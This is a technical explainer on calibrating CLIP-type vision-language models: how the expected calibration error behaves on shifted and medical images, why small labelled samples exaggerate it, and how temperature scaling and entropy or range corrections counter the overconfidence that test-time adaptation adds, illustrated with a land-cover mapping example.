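Calibration fitted on ordinary images sometimes carries over to shifted ones. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the others. But after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on ordinary ImageNet pictures, they remained reasonably well calibrated on shifted versions of ImageNet. These test sets mostly show everyday objects.

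Results on medical images are much worse. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight contrastive VLMs on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Four were versions of CLIP, and four had been trained on medical images and text. The benchmark covered 546 combinations of model, dataset and calibration method, each run with three random seeds, for a total of 1,638 runs. Coverage was uneven, with 78% of the runs using retinal photographs. Only two models were tested on X-rays and another two on tissue slides.

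In most runs, the researchers first adapted the model with prompt tuning, which replaces words in the label texts with numbers learned from labelled images, in this case 16 per class. The table shows the results, in percent, for grading diabetic eye disease after prompt tuning and without any calibration method. "Shifted" means the images came from collections other than the one used for tuning.

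| Model | Main training data | Accuracy, same collection | ECE, same collection | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | General | 67.9 | 4.4 | 52.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | General | 68.3 | 5.8 | 41.9 | 17.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | General | 69.2 | 4.4 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | General | 68.1 | 3.9 | 43.6 | 15.8 |
| MedCLIP | Medical | 59.8 | 6.7 | 52.7 | 24.0 |
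| BioMedCLIP | Biomedical | 67.5 | 3.9 | 59.5 | 15.1 |
| PLIP | Tissue slides | 68.1 | 3.4 | 55.4 | 12.8 |
| QuiltNet | Tissue slides | 66.5 | 3.5 | 40.1 | 15.4 |

The ECE roughly tripled or worse for every model. An ECE of 4% on familiar images was no protection.

A hospital's old data may be a poor guide to which calibration method will work best on new data, even apart from giving an ECE that is too optimistic. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven options, including no calibration, by their ECE on the original collection and again on each shifted one. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders. Over 30 transfers, the mean correlation was −0.06 and the median −0.05. Seventeen correlations were negative and thirteen positive, and none was significantly positive.

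The lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself, because with seven options a single test is significant only if at least 18 of the 21 pairs keep their order. The average close to zero is stronger evidence. Some of the reordering must be noise, though. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the uncalibrated model and one calibration method had almost the same ECE on the original collections (4.44% and 4.45%), while changing the random seed typically moved a model's ECE by between 0.25 and 2.5 points. When the researchers measured calibration with equally filled bins instead, some rankings for retinal photographs partly carried over. The reported results also seem to include copying errors, since one method's results on the original retinal collections are identical to the last digit for MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, and again for PLIP and QuiltNet.

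Other reversals are large. A method by Murugesan and colleagues, which keeps the logits within the range of the untuned model, gave CLIP ViT-B/16 an ECE of 26.5% on the original collections, six times that of the uncalibrated model. On the shifted collections, its ECE was 15.8%, less than half of the uncalibrated model's 33.7%. Anyone choosing a method on the original data would have rejected it. No method was reliable on both the original and shifted collections. Sharifdeen and colleagues' own training method had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on the original collections, but in only 4 of 12 on the shifted ones.

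They also conclude that medical pretraining generally improves calibration but doesn't guarantee it. On chest X-rays, for example, MedCLIP had an ECE of 24% on the original collections and 29% on the shifted one, while BioMedCLIP, which was trained on a much broader set of biomedical images, had 8% and 9%. The advantage over general models is less certain than this conclusion suggests, because the two types were compared only on retinal photographs. In the table above, the average ECE on the original collections is 4.6% for the general models and 4.4% for the medical ones. On shifted images, the averages are 20.4% and 16.8%, and CLIP ViT-B/16 alone accounts for that difference. The best-calibrated model in the table, PLIP, was trained mainly on tissue slides, so familiarity with retinas can't explain its result.

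### Labelling a random sample

The office therefore needs labels from its own territory. It should draw tiles at random from all those the model will classify, define the labels in advance, and hide the model's answers from whoever labels the tiles. The few dozen tiles it already has are suitable only if the surveyor chose them at random. If the surveyor picked tiles that were near roads or easy to recognise, the model will probably look better than it is.

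The office can start by comparing mean confidence with overall accuracy, because this comparison uses every label at once. If 40 of 50 answers are right, the accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better in small samples than the simplest formula. A mean confidence of 95% would be clear evidence of overconfidence, while 85% would be compatible with good calibration. Next, the office can sort the tiles by confidence, divide them into a few groups of equal size, and report each group's accuracy with its own interval. Ten groups of five would be nearly useless, because even four right answers out of five give an interval from 38% to 96%.

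### Why a small sample exaggerates the error

The ECE doesn't show this uncertainty, because it counts every chance deviation as miscalibration. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives every tile a confidence of 80%, and 50 labelled tiles are split into ten groups of five, a group's accuracy matches its confidence only if exactly four of its answers are right.

| Right answers out of five | Probability | Gap from 0.80 |
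|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.40 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.007 | 0.60 or 0.80 |

The average gap and the average ECE are both 0.13, although the true calibration error is zero. In 95% of such samples, this perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of at least 0.08, higher than the 0.072 that Jiang and colleagues measured for CLIP on EuroSAT.

More labels help only slowly, since the exaggeration shrinks with the square root of their number:

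| Labels | 95% interval if 80% are right | Average ECE of the perfect model, ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67–89% | 0.131 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 0.070 |
| 500 | 76–83% | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 79–81% | 0.010 |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias with simulated data that imitated ten real image classifiers. Because they had set the true calibration error, they could measure how far each estimate was from it. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes well-calibrated models hard to recognise. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the bias can differ in size between models, so comparing two models does not necessarily cancel it.

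Bins with equal numbers of predictions were consistently less biased than bins of equal width. A further improvement is to subtract the part of the gap that chance alone would produce. This is easiest with squared gaps. For a group of $n_b$ tiles with mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and accuracy $\bar y_b$, the corrected value is

$$(\bar y_b-\bar c_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}$$

If three of five answers are right at 80% confidence, the squared gap is 0.04, and subtracting the correction of 0.06 leaves an estimate of −0.02. Negative values like this allow the estimates for a perfectly calibrated model to average zero over many samples. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends a corrected estimate for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. *A Confidence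 Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a confidence interval for the squared error.

Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimate, which uses as many equally filled bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin. It had the smallest bias for realistic, imperfect models, but the subtraction method did better for perfectly calibrated ones. The choice of estimate can change which recalibration method looks best. For each of ten classifiers, they used a careful reference estimate of the error to pick the best of three recalibration methods. The standard ECE led to the same pick for three classifiers, and their own estimate did so for seven.

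### How many labels are enough

Roelofs and colleagues also simulated how often a test would detect miscalibration. With fewer than 500 labels, it reliably detected only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 labels. They used squared gaps, so these figures don't convert exactly to ordinary ECE, but they are similar in scale to those in the table above.

Guaranteeing a limit on the calibration error takes far more labels. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives upper limits that hold with a stated probability for any sample size. This requires an assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, because accuracy could otherwise jump up and down between the observed confidence values. The paper's best method adds a little random noise to each confidence, which smooths out such jumps and barely affects the AUROC.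 It still needs about ten million labelled examples to determine the error to within one or two percentage points.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for longer. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated a perfectly calibrated model for predicting deterioration in covid-19 patients and drew 100 calibration curves, each from 100 patients. The curves scattered widely around the correct line. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, but *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that even 200 of each can be too few to assess calibration. It recommends simulating the planned study first.

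Before labeling any tiles, the office can simulate the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model. It takes the model's confidences on a random sample of tiles, randomly marks each answer right or wrong, with the probability of right equal to the model's confidence, and computes the ECE. Repeating this several thousand times shows the range of values to expect with that many labels. Only an ECE from the real labels that is well above this range is evidence of miscalibration.

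More modest questions need fewer labels. If the model is right 80% of the time but has a mean confidence of 90%, a random sample of about 125 labels will detect the gap four times out of five. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 500. Comparing two models can also take hundreds of labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) found that, in one case, it took about 750 labelled questions to confirm that one language model had a lower ECE than a closely related one. The office can detect gross overconfidence with 50 labels and roughly compare three or four confidence groups with a few hundred, but it can't expect to measure ECE to within a point or two.

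Choosing carefully which tiles to label can make a small number of labels more informative. The office might label more of the low-confidence tiles, where it expects most errors, but it must then correct for that choice. Suppose 90% of tiles have high confidence and are right 90% of the time, while the other 10% are right 40% of the time. The true accuracy is 85%, but a sample with 25 tiles of each kind would show 65% unless the office weighted the two groups by their real shares. *Active Testing* (2021) gives a general version of this method, which selects the most informative test images one at a time and corrects for the selection. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) also uses predictions from a second, powerful model to reduce noise in the estimate, and reaches valid intervals with substantially fewer labels.

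These methods estimate averages over images, such as accuracy or log loss. The ECE takes absolute values after grouping, so it isn't such an average, and the methods don't directly reduce the number of labels needed to estimate it. If the office uses some of its labels to correct the model's confidence, it also needs to reserve others to test whether the correction worked.

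## Rescaling confidence with a small or borrowed calibration set

Suppose the surveyor labels 50 randomly chosen tiles and finds that the model is more confident than it is accurate. The office can't retrain the model with so few labels, but it can correct the confidence with a single number, called the temperature. The standard method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in general. An office with no labels can borrow a temperature that someone else fitted for the same model on other images.

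### Fitting the temperature

The office runs the model once on each labelled tile and stores the logits with the correct label. It then searches for the positive number $T$, the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss when it divides every logit by $T$. If $\ell_{i,k}$ is the logit of label $k$ for tile $i$, and $y_i$ is the true label, the search is for

$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(\ell_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\ell_{i,k}/T)}$$

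From then on, the office divides the logits of every new tile by $T^*$ before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For CLIP, a temperature of 1.5 has the same effect as lowering the logit scale from 100 to about 67.

Suppose there are two labels, and the top label leads by 3 logits on every tile (a difference of 0.03 in cosine). The softmax gives each answer a confidence of 95%, but only 44 of the 50 answers (88%) are right.

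| Temperature | Lead after dividing | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.409 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.367 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.381 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.433 |

Log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.5, where confidence equals accuracy. Real tiles have many different leads, so the best temperature is a compromise between them. The search takes moments, because the model doesn't have to run again and the log loss has only one minimum. Minimising the ECE directly would be less reliable, because the ECE jumps whenever a tile changes bins.

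Fitting a single temperature takes few labels, but 50 labels still leave it quite uncertain. In the example, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from 76% to 94%, which corresponds to temperatures from 2.6 down to 1.1. With 176 right answers out of 200, the temperature range narrows to 1.2–1.9.

A single labelling mistake can distort the model's confidence on every tile. Suppose the surveyor mislabels one extra tile, on which the model's correct answer leads by 12 logits. This raises the fitted temperature from 1.5 to 2.2 and lowers the confidence on all the other tiles from 88% to 80%. A second person should therefore check the labels of the tiles on which the model is most confident, including those where the surveyor and the model agree, because rechecking only the disagreements would favour the model.

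### Why the ranking barely moves

Dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. With two labels and the same divisor for every image, the ranking of images by confidence also stays the same, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits.

With more than two candidate labels, changing the temperature can reverse which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has a single serious competing label, 2 logits behind the top label, and another has five, each 4 logits behind. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 88% and 92%. At 1.5, they are 79% and 74%, because raising the temperature increases the relative weight of distant labels more than that of close ones.

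Such swaps make little difference in practice. When Lin and colleagues added temperature scaling to CLIP ViT-B/32, the AUROC for error detection fell from 0.807 to 0.806 on ImageNet and stayed at 0.633 on EuroSAT. It changed by about 0.001 or less on their other three datasets. On EuroSAT's satellite tiles, a confidence cut-off lets through as many wrong answers as before.

Scaling does affect rules that use a fixed confidence threshold. If the office accepts every tile above 90% and has a person check the rest, then in the two-label example the person would check no tiles without scaling and all of them at a temperature of 1.5. Scaling helps the office estimate how many errors to expect, but doesn't help it find them.

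### The case for borrowing a temperature

Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, proposed fitting one temperature for each CLIP model. They fitted it on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of a …" and applied it unchanged to other datasets and prompts. The best temperature was about 1.55 for one model and about 1.35 for another, and it varied little across datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes.

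They tested nine models on three other datasets. The table shows the average ECE in percent.

| Models | No scaling | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the target's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trained on 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Two trained on 12 or 15 million pairs | 26.6 | 6.9 | 3.0 |

The borrowed temperature reduced calibration error for all nine models. Using labels from the target data removed at least 46% of the remaining error for each model, so borrowing is a fallback for when those labels are missing.

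Tu and colleagues tested 35 VLMs in 2024, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. After temperature scaling, the VLMs' average ECE was about 0.05. For conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet, scaling raised the average to 0.15. On four shifted test sets, the VLMs' ECE stopped improving once the calibration set had 40 to 50 labeled images, even though two of the tasks had 345 and 1,000 classes, so most of their classes had no calibration image.

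These 40 to 50 images came from the source data. They are enough to fit a borrowed temperature, but they don't replace labels from the target. The results are averages over ten random draws, so an office with a single draw may do worse.

The calibration set didn't need to have the same classes as the test set. A temperature fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 reduced the ECE on ImageNet's sketches and renditions. Temperatures also transferred between broad labels such as "bag" and narrow ones such as "backpack", and from one phrasing to others. More flexible methods are harder to transfer. Vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000 images and works only if the labels stay the same.

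Tu and colleagues also tried calibrating without real photographs. They used GPT-3, a language model, to write descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce one picture per class from them. Temperatures fitted on these pictures lowered the average ECE on sketches from 0.17 to 0.07, although it was still 0.12 for one group of 17 animal classes. The mapping office could generate satellite tiles in the same way. But if the generated tiles were easier to classify than real ones, the temperature would be too low and leave the model overconfident.

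### Where one number fails

Newer results are more mixed. Baumann and colleagues fitted a temperature for CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested it on seven other datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy (%) | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | Human actions | 59.8 | 11.52 | 3.61 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 67.2 | 8.71 | 2.67 |
| Flowers-102 | Flowers | 69.0 | 6.59 | 5.51 |
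| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 73.8 | 6.31 | 3.07 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 74.5 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 80.2 | 3.91 | 4.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, ten classes | 93.6 | 1.45 | 1.88 |

The ECE fell on five datasets and rose on two. Before rescaling, the model was most accurate and best calibrated on those two, so correcting for overconfidence on ImageNet probably left it underconfident there. The increases are small, and the average still fell from 6.2% to 3.8%. Averages can hide such increases, though. Levine and colleagues averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, and in Baumann and colleagues' results the average ECE for these three falls from 5.5% to 2.5% even though it rises on CIFAR-10.

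A temperature carries over to new data if the model's lead, the gap between its top two logits, shrinks in step with its accuracy. Suppose the model leads by 3 logits on familiar tiles and is right 95% of the time. If it leads by only 1 logit on unfamiliar tiles and is right 73% of the time, a temperature of 1 is correct for both groups. But if it still leads by 3 logits on the unfamiliar tiles and is right only 73% of the time, those tiles need a temperature of 3. Fitting one temperature to a calibration set with equal numbers of both gives about 1.8, which puts the confidence at 84% on every tile. The ECE over the whole set is then zero, even though the confidence is 11 points too low on familiar tiles and 11 points too high on unfamiliar ones. No single temperature can correct both groups, because the model's lead is the same on each.

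*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the ECE of zero-shot CLIP ranged from 1.60% on a set of everyday objects to 9.12% on EuroSAT, which suggests how much the required correction can vary. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer under distribution shift. It proposes choosing the temperature without labels, by matching the VLM's predictions to those of a classifier trained for the task. But such a classifier tends to become overconfident under shift, and the VLM would then inherit the error.

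Scaling can also push confidence in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that several recent conventional image classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet. Temperature scaling corrected this well on new ImageNet pictures, cutting the ECE of one network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily damaged pictures, it raised the ECE of another network, EVA, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest.

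A temperature fitted on undamaged pictures can make calibration worse on damaged ones, because shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. The fit chooses a temperature of about 0.63, which raises the confidence to 90%. If the accuracy of such answers then drops to 80% on damaged pictures, the original 80% would have been right and the scaled 90% is 10 points too high. This may also be why scaling left Tu and colleagues' conventional classifiers less well calibrated.

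How much temperature scaling helps also depends on how the model was trained. In an experiment on recognising everyday postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) found that one shared temperature helped CLIP-type models more than SigLIP. The paper attributes this to SigLIP's yes-or-no training, in which labels do not compete. A temperature borrowed from CLIP is therefore a poor choice for SigLIP.

### From everyday photographs to medical images

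Most of the good results for borrowed temperatures come from ImageNet variants and similar datasets of everyday objects. When a dog appears as a rough sketch, the model has less detail to use, so the gap between its scores for "dog" and "wolf" may well shrink as errors become more common. Tu and colleagues advise caution in healthcare, since factors they did not study may affect calibration there.

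A grade of diabetic eye disease can depend on a few tiny spots in photographs that otherwise look alike. If the encoder misses the spots, the top label's lead over the others comes mostly from the model's fixed preference for certain label texts, and the size of that lead is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Temperature scaling can't remove this preference because it multiplies all differences between logits by the same factor. It also can't bring the highest probability below 20% when there are five grades. Untuned CLIP ViT-B/16 got only 8% right on one of Sharifdeen and colleagues' retinal collections, so its ECE there would be at least 12 points at any temperature.

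Training on medical data doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) found severe calibration errors in medical VLMs used without tuning, often with high confidence in wrong answers. When Hekler and colleagues retrained conventional networks on medical images, scaling and similar corrections worked about as well on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, but less well on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' retinal tests, temperature scaling raised the average ECE of all eight prompt-tuned models on the original collections and of four of them on shifted collections.

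### Using it and checking the result

Temperature scaling suits a model that is overconfident or underconfident by a similar amount everywhere. The office can check for this by comparing accuracy with confidence in each confidence group of its labelled sample. If accuracy is lower than confidence in every group, one temperature may correct most of the error. If the model is overconfident in the top group but underconfident in the bottom one, lowering every confidence will improve calibration in the top group and worsen it in the bottom one.

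The office can then leave its confidence scores unscaled, borrow a temperature fitted on ImageNet for exactly the same model, or fit one on its own tiles. With 50 labels, the borrowed temperature is often the sensible choice. Levine and colleagues found temperatures of 1.35 and 1.55, both well inside the range of 1.1 to 2.6 from the two-label example, so the office would have no good reason, based on its labels, to prefer another value. With a few hundred labels, its own temperature should usually be better.

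The office should compare the candidates on tiles not used for fitting. With 100 labeled tiles, it can divide them into five groups of 20, fit the temperature on four groups, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. Log loss is the best measure because it uses every tile directly and needs no bins. If scaling doesn't lower the log loss, the office should keep the original confidences. Otherwise, it can fit the temperature on all 100 tiles for the final map.

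Next, the office should compare mean confidence with accuracy, first over all tiles and then separately for valleys, for mountains, and for each of the most common predicted labels. Mean confidence can match accuracy overall even when the model is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, as with the familiar and unfamiliar tiles above.

The temperature is fitted to one version of the model, so the office should repeat the checks after any change to the encoder, the label list or the type of image. Adapting the model to new images also makes an old temperature less reliable. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on four ImageNet variants, one adaptation method raised CLIP's average ECE from 5.0% to 12.1%, and a temperature fitted on source data reduced it only to 6.7%.

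If the fitted temperature is so high that almost every tile gets a confidence near 10%, the equal share for ten labels, the logits contain hardly any usable information about land cover. The office then needs a different model or better label texts.

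## Adapting the model to new data without making it overconfident

When the logits contain too little information about land cover, rescaling can't help, but adapting the model to the new tiles might. Jiang and colleagues tested five label-free adaptation methods on EuroSAT. The most accurate, DLAE, adjusts the logits during use. It raised CLIP's accuracy from 42.0% to 58.3%, but also raised its ECE from 7.2% to 18.2%. Adaptation often has this side effect because the usual training objectives reward higher confidence even when accuracy stays the same.

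### Prompts, adapters and test-time adaptation

Methods for scarce data leave most or all of CLIP's encoders unchanged and adjust something much smaller.

Prompt learning, also called prompt tuning, is the method Sharifdeen and colleagues used on medical images. In CoOp, an early and widely used version, a few lists of learned numbers replace the words "a photo of a". Training adjusts these numbers to lower the log loss, also called cross-entropy.

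Adapters work on the model's final embeddings. CLIP-Adapter passes them through small extra layers and mixes the results with the originals. TaskRes adds a learned correction to each label's text embedding. Tip-Adapter stores the embeddings of the labelled images and raises a label's score when the new image resembles stored images with that label. A standard adapter learns a single value for each parameter, whereas a Bayesian adapter learns a range of plausible values.

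Test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled images that the model has to classify. The standard method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), makes 63 randomly altered copies of an image and computes label probabilities for the original and each copy. It averages the probabilities from the most confident 10% of these predictions, then adjusts the prompt by one small step to lower the entropy of that average. It classifies the original image with the new prompt and resets the prompt for the next image.

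Other methods carry information from one image to the next. TDA, for example, stores confidently classified images and compares later ones with them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods and found that none was best for every kind of shift. TPT raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.9% on four ImageNet variants but made almost no difference on artificially damaged images (25.51% before and 25.55% after).

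### Why confidence rises

A prompt with four learned "words" of 512 numbers each gives training 2,048 numbers to adjust, while eight tiles for each of ten classes provide only 80 examples. The model may well learn to classify all 80 correctly. Training can then keep lowering the loss just by raising the model's confidence, as in the large networks that Guo and colleagues studied.

If a model choosing between two labels scores the correct one 3 logits higher on every training tile, doubling that lead cuts the training loss from 0.049 to 0.002. On new tiles, where the model's chosen label has the same 3-logit lead but is right only 88% of the time, doubling the lead raises the log loss from 0.41 to 0.72. The training loss doesn't show this increase because the model makes no mistakes on the training tiles.

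TPT has no labels, so it lowers the entropy instead:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

TPT adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the model's average prediction across altered copies of an image. When the predictions for the copies differ, this pushes them towards the same label, but TPT can lower the entropy just as well by making an existing answer more confident. With two labels, moving from a 60/40 prediction to a 99/1 prediction lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.06, whether the favoured label is right or wrong. Entropy is still a sensible signal, since Huang and colleagues found that batches with lower entropy tended to have higher accuracy.

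*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured how test-time adaptation affects the calibration of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. All twelve variants with reported calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE), both on ten specialised datasets and on ImageNet with four of its versions. ECALP, which spreads labels between similar images, had the highest accuracy on the specialised datasets (59.4%, against 55.8% for the original model) but also the highest ECE (32.2%, against 5.7%). On the ImageNet datasets, its accuracy was 46.1% and its ECE was 53.0%, which implies a mean confidence of 99% if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

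Adaptation also made it harder to detect images whose class was not on the label list. Sheng and colleagues removed half the labels from each list and measured how well images of the listed classes could be separated from the rest. The AUROC was 0.662 for the original model and between 0.621 and 0.656 for seven methods that adapt to one image at a time.

Combining two kinds of adaptation can make calibration even worse. In *A-TPT*, Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025) started TPT from an existing CoOp prompt trained on ImageNet. On EuroSAT, this raised accuracy only from 40.1% to 40.6% but doubled the ECE from 15.3% to 31.3%.

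### The range of the logits

An earlier explanation of overconfidence in conventional classifiers blamed the norm of the logits, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Murugesan and colleagues argued in 2024 that for adapted CLIP models the cause is the range, the difference between the highest and the lowest logit. They prove two propositions:

- Adding the same positive number to a set of non-negative logits increases their norm but leaves every softmax probability unchanged.
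- Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 increases both their range and the highest probability.

The first proposition shows that a larger logit norm need not mean higher confidence. The second is weaker evidence that the logit range explains overconfidence, since multiplying the logits increases both their range and their norm. The measurements are more persuasive because in adapted models with worse calibration than the original, the norm had fallen while the range had grown.

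Their simplest correction gives each image's adapted logits the same range as its zero-shot logits, the ones from the unadapted model. With $R$ for the range, it is

$$\ell'_k=\frac{R^{\text{zero-shot}}}{R^{\text{adapted}}}\big(\ell_k-\ell_{\min}\big)+\ell^{\text{zero-shot}}_{\min}$$

This amounts to a separate temperature for each image, $R^{\text{adapted}}/R^{\text{zero-shot}}$, and needs no labels.

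Prompts and adapters were trained on 16 ImageNet images per class and tested on four shifted variants. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, zero-shot CLIP had an average ECE of 4.8%. CLIP-Adapter raised it to 7.8%, and the correction reduced it to 4.4%. For CoOp, the correction reduced ECE from 6.6% to 4.9%. CLIP-Adapter also lowered accuracy on the shifted images from 57.2% to 50.6%, a loss that temperature scaling cannot reverse.

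The correction helped TPT less. Over eleven datasets with ResNet-50, TPT raised the ECE from 5.0% to 11.3%, and the correction reduced it only to 9.3%. Shrinking the range further does not solve the problem. When Murugesan and colleagues halved the zero-shot range for CoOp, the ECE rose from 7.8% to 24.4%, presumably because the model became underconfident.

The range doesn't reflect changes to the logits between the highest and lowest. The invented tile from earlier has logits of 26 for pasture, 25 for annual crop and 22 for forest. If adaptation lowers annual crop to 22, the confidence in pasture rises from 72% to 96%, but the range stays at 4, so the correction changes nothing.

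### More confidence in the same answer

Jiang and colleagues separated changes in accuracy from changes in confidence by looking only at images whose predicted label stayed the same after adaptation, since accuracy on these images can't have changed. The table shows their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A.

| Method | What it adapts | Images with the same label (%) | Rise in confidence (points) | Rise in ECE (points) |
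|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | The prompt | 82.9 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| TPS | The label texts' embeddings | 65.9 | 29.7 | 20.3 |
| TDA | A store of past images | 89.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| DPE | Text embeddings and averages of past images | 61.2 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

For most of the pictures, then, adaptation changed only the confidence. The rise in ECE follows almost directly, because when accuracy is fixed, extra confidence adds to the calibration error unless the model was underconfident before. CLIP probably was slightly underconfident on some of these pictures, which would explain why the ECE rose by less than the confidence.

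TDA makes the model more confident even though it doesn't minimise entropy, probably because the images it stores carry the model's own earlier labels. When a new image resembles the stored ones, they add to a score that was already the highest.

Across methods and datasets, larger drops in entropy were associated with larger increases in ECE. The pattern was similar for individual ImageNet-A images whose entropy fell. The further it fell, the more the gain in confidence exceeded the gain in accuracy. Images whose entropy rose showed no consistent relationship.

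### Restoring the original entropy

Jiang and colleagues therefore use the entropy of the zero-shot prediction as a lower limit. If an image's entropy is below that limit after adaptation, they divide its logits by the smallest temperature that restores it:

$$T_i=\min\big\{T\ge 1:\;H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_i/T)\big)\ge H_i^{\text{zero-shot}}\big\}$$

All other images keep their adapted probabilities. Entropy rises with temperature unless all the logits are equal, so a simple search finds the right temperature. In the pasture example, the entropy was 0.64 before adaptation and 0.18 after. A temperature of 1.9 restores the entropy to 0.64 and gives pasture a confidence of 80%, which is above the original 72% because the remaining probability is now spread evenly over the other two labels.

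The entropy correction lowered the average ECE of all five adaptation methods. Over ImageNet and ten other datasets, TPT's average fell from 9.3% to 4.7%, TPS's from 24.3% to 7.4% and DPE's from 17.2% to 4.5%. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 4.3%. In every comparison using ViT-B/16, the correction also gave a lower average ECE than range matching or a single temperature fitted on source data.

These results suggest that a growing range does not fully explain the overconfidence. On the four ImageNet variants, matching the range for TPT removed nearly all of the difference in range but lowered the ECE only from 12.1% to 10.0%. Restoring the entropy lowered the ECE to 5.6%, even though a difference in range remained. A growing range may still contribute to overconfidence, since matching it helped on average.

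The office would care most about EuroSAT, where the results are less clear-cut. Zero-shot CLIP has 42.0% accuracy and an ECE of 7.2%.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE, uncorrected (%) | Range matched (%) | Temperature from source (%) | Entropy restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 42.3 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 9.7 |
| TPS | 44.6 | 49.0 | 31.4 | 33.9 | 16.2 |
| TDA | 55.2 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
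| DPE | 49.4 | 37.0 | 17.1 | 26.2 | 11.2 |
| DLAE | 58.3 | 18.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

TPT more than doubled the ECE while raising accuracy by only 0.3 points, so it would be a poor choice even with the correction. TDA raised accuracy by 13 points and was slightly better calibrated than the original model. Its added confidence was largely justified, and all three corrections made its calibration worse.

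### When the original confidence is wrong

The entropy correction relies on the zero-shot model being about as uncertain as it should be. Jiang and colleagues show that it fails on Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects on which zero-shot CLIP is underconfident. DPE raised the confidence and lowered the ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%. Restoring the entropy removed the added confidence and raised the ECE to 5.4%.

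In their tables, the correction raised the ECE in 12 of the 75 combinations of five methods and 15 datasets. Eight of the 12 involve Caltech101 or a dataset of pet breeds, both of which CLIP classifies with about 90% accuracy. The increases were at most 3.7 points, while the reductions were often above 10, so the correction is a reasonable default for ordinary photographs.

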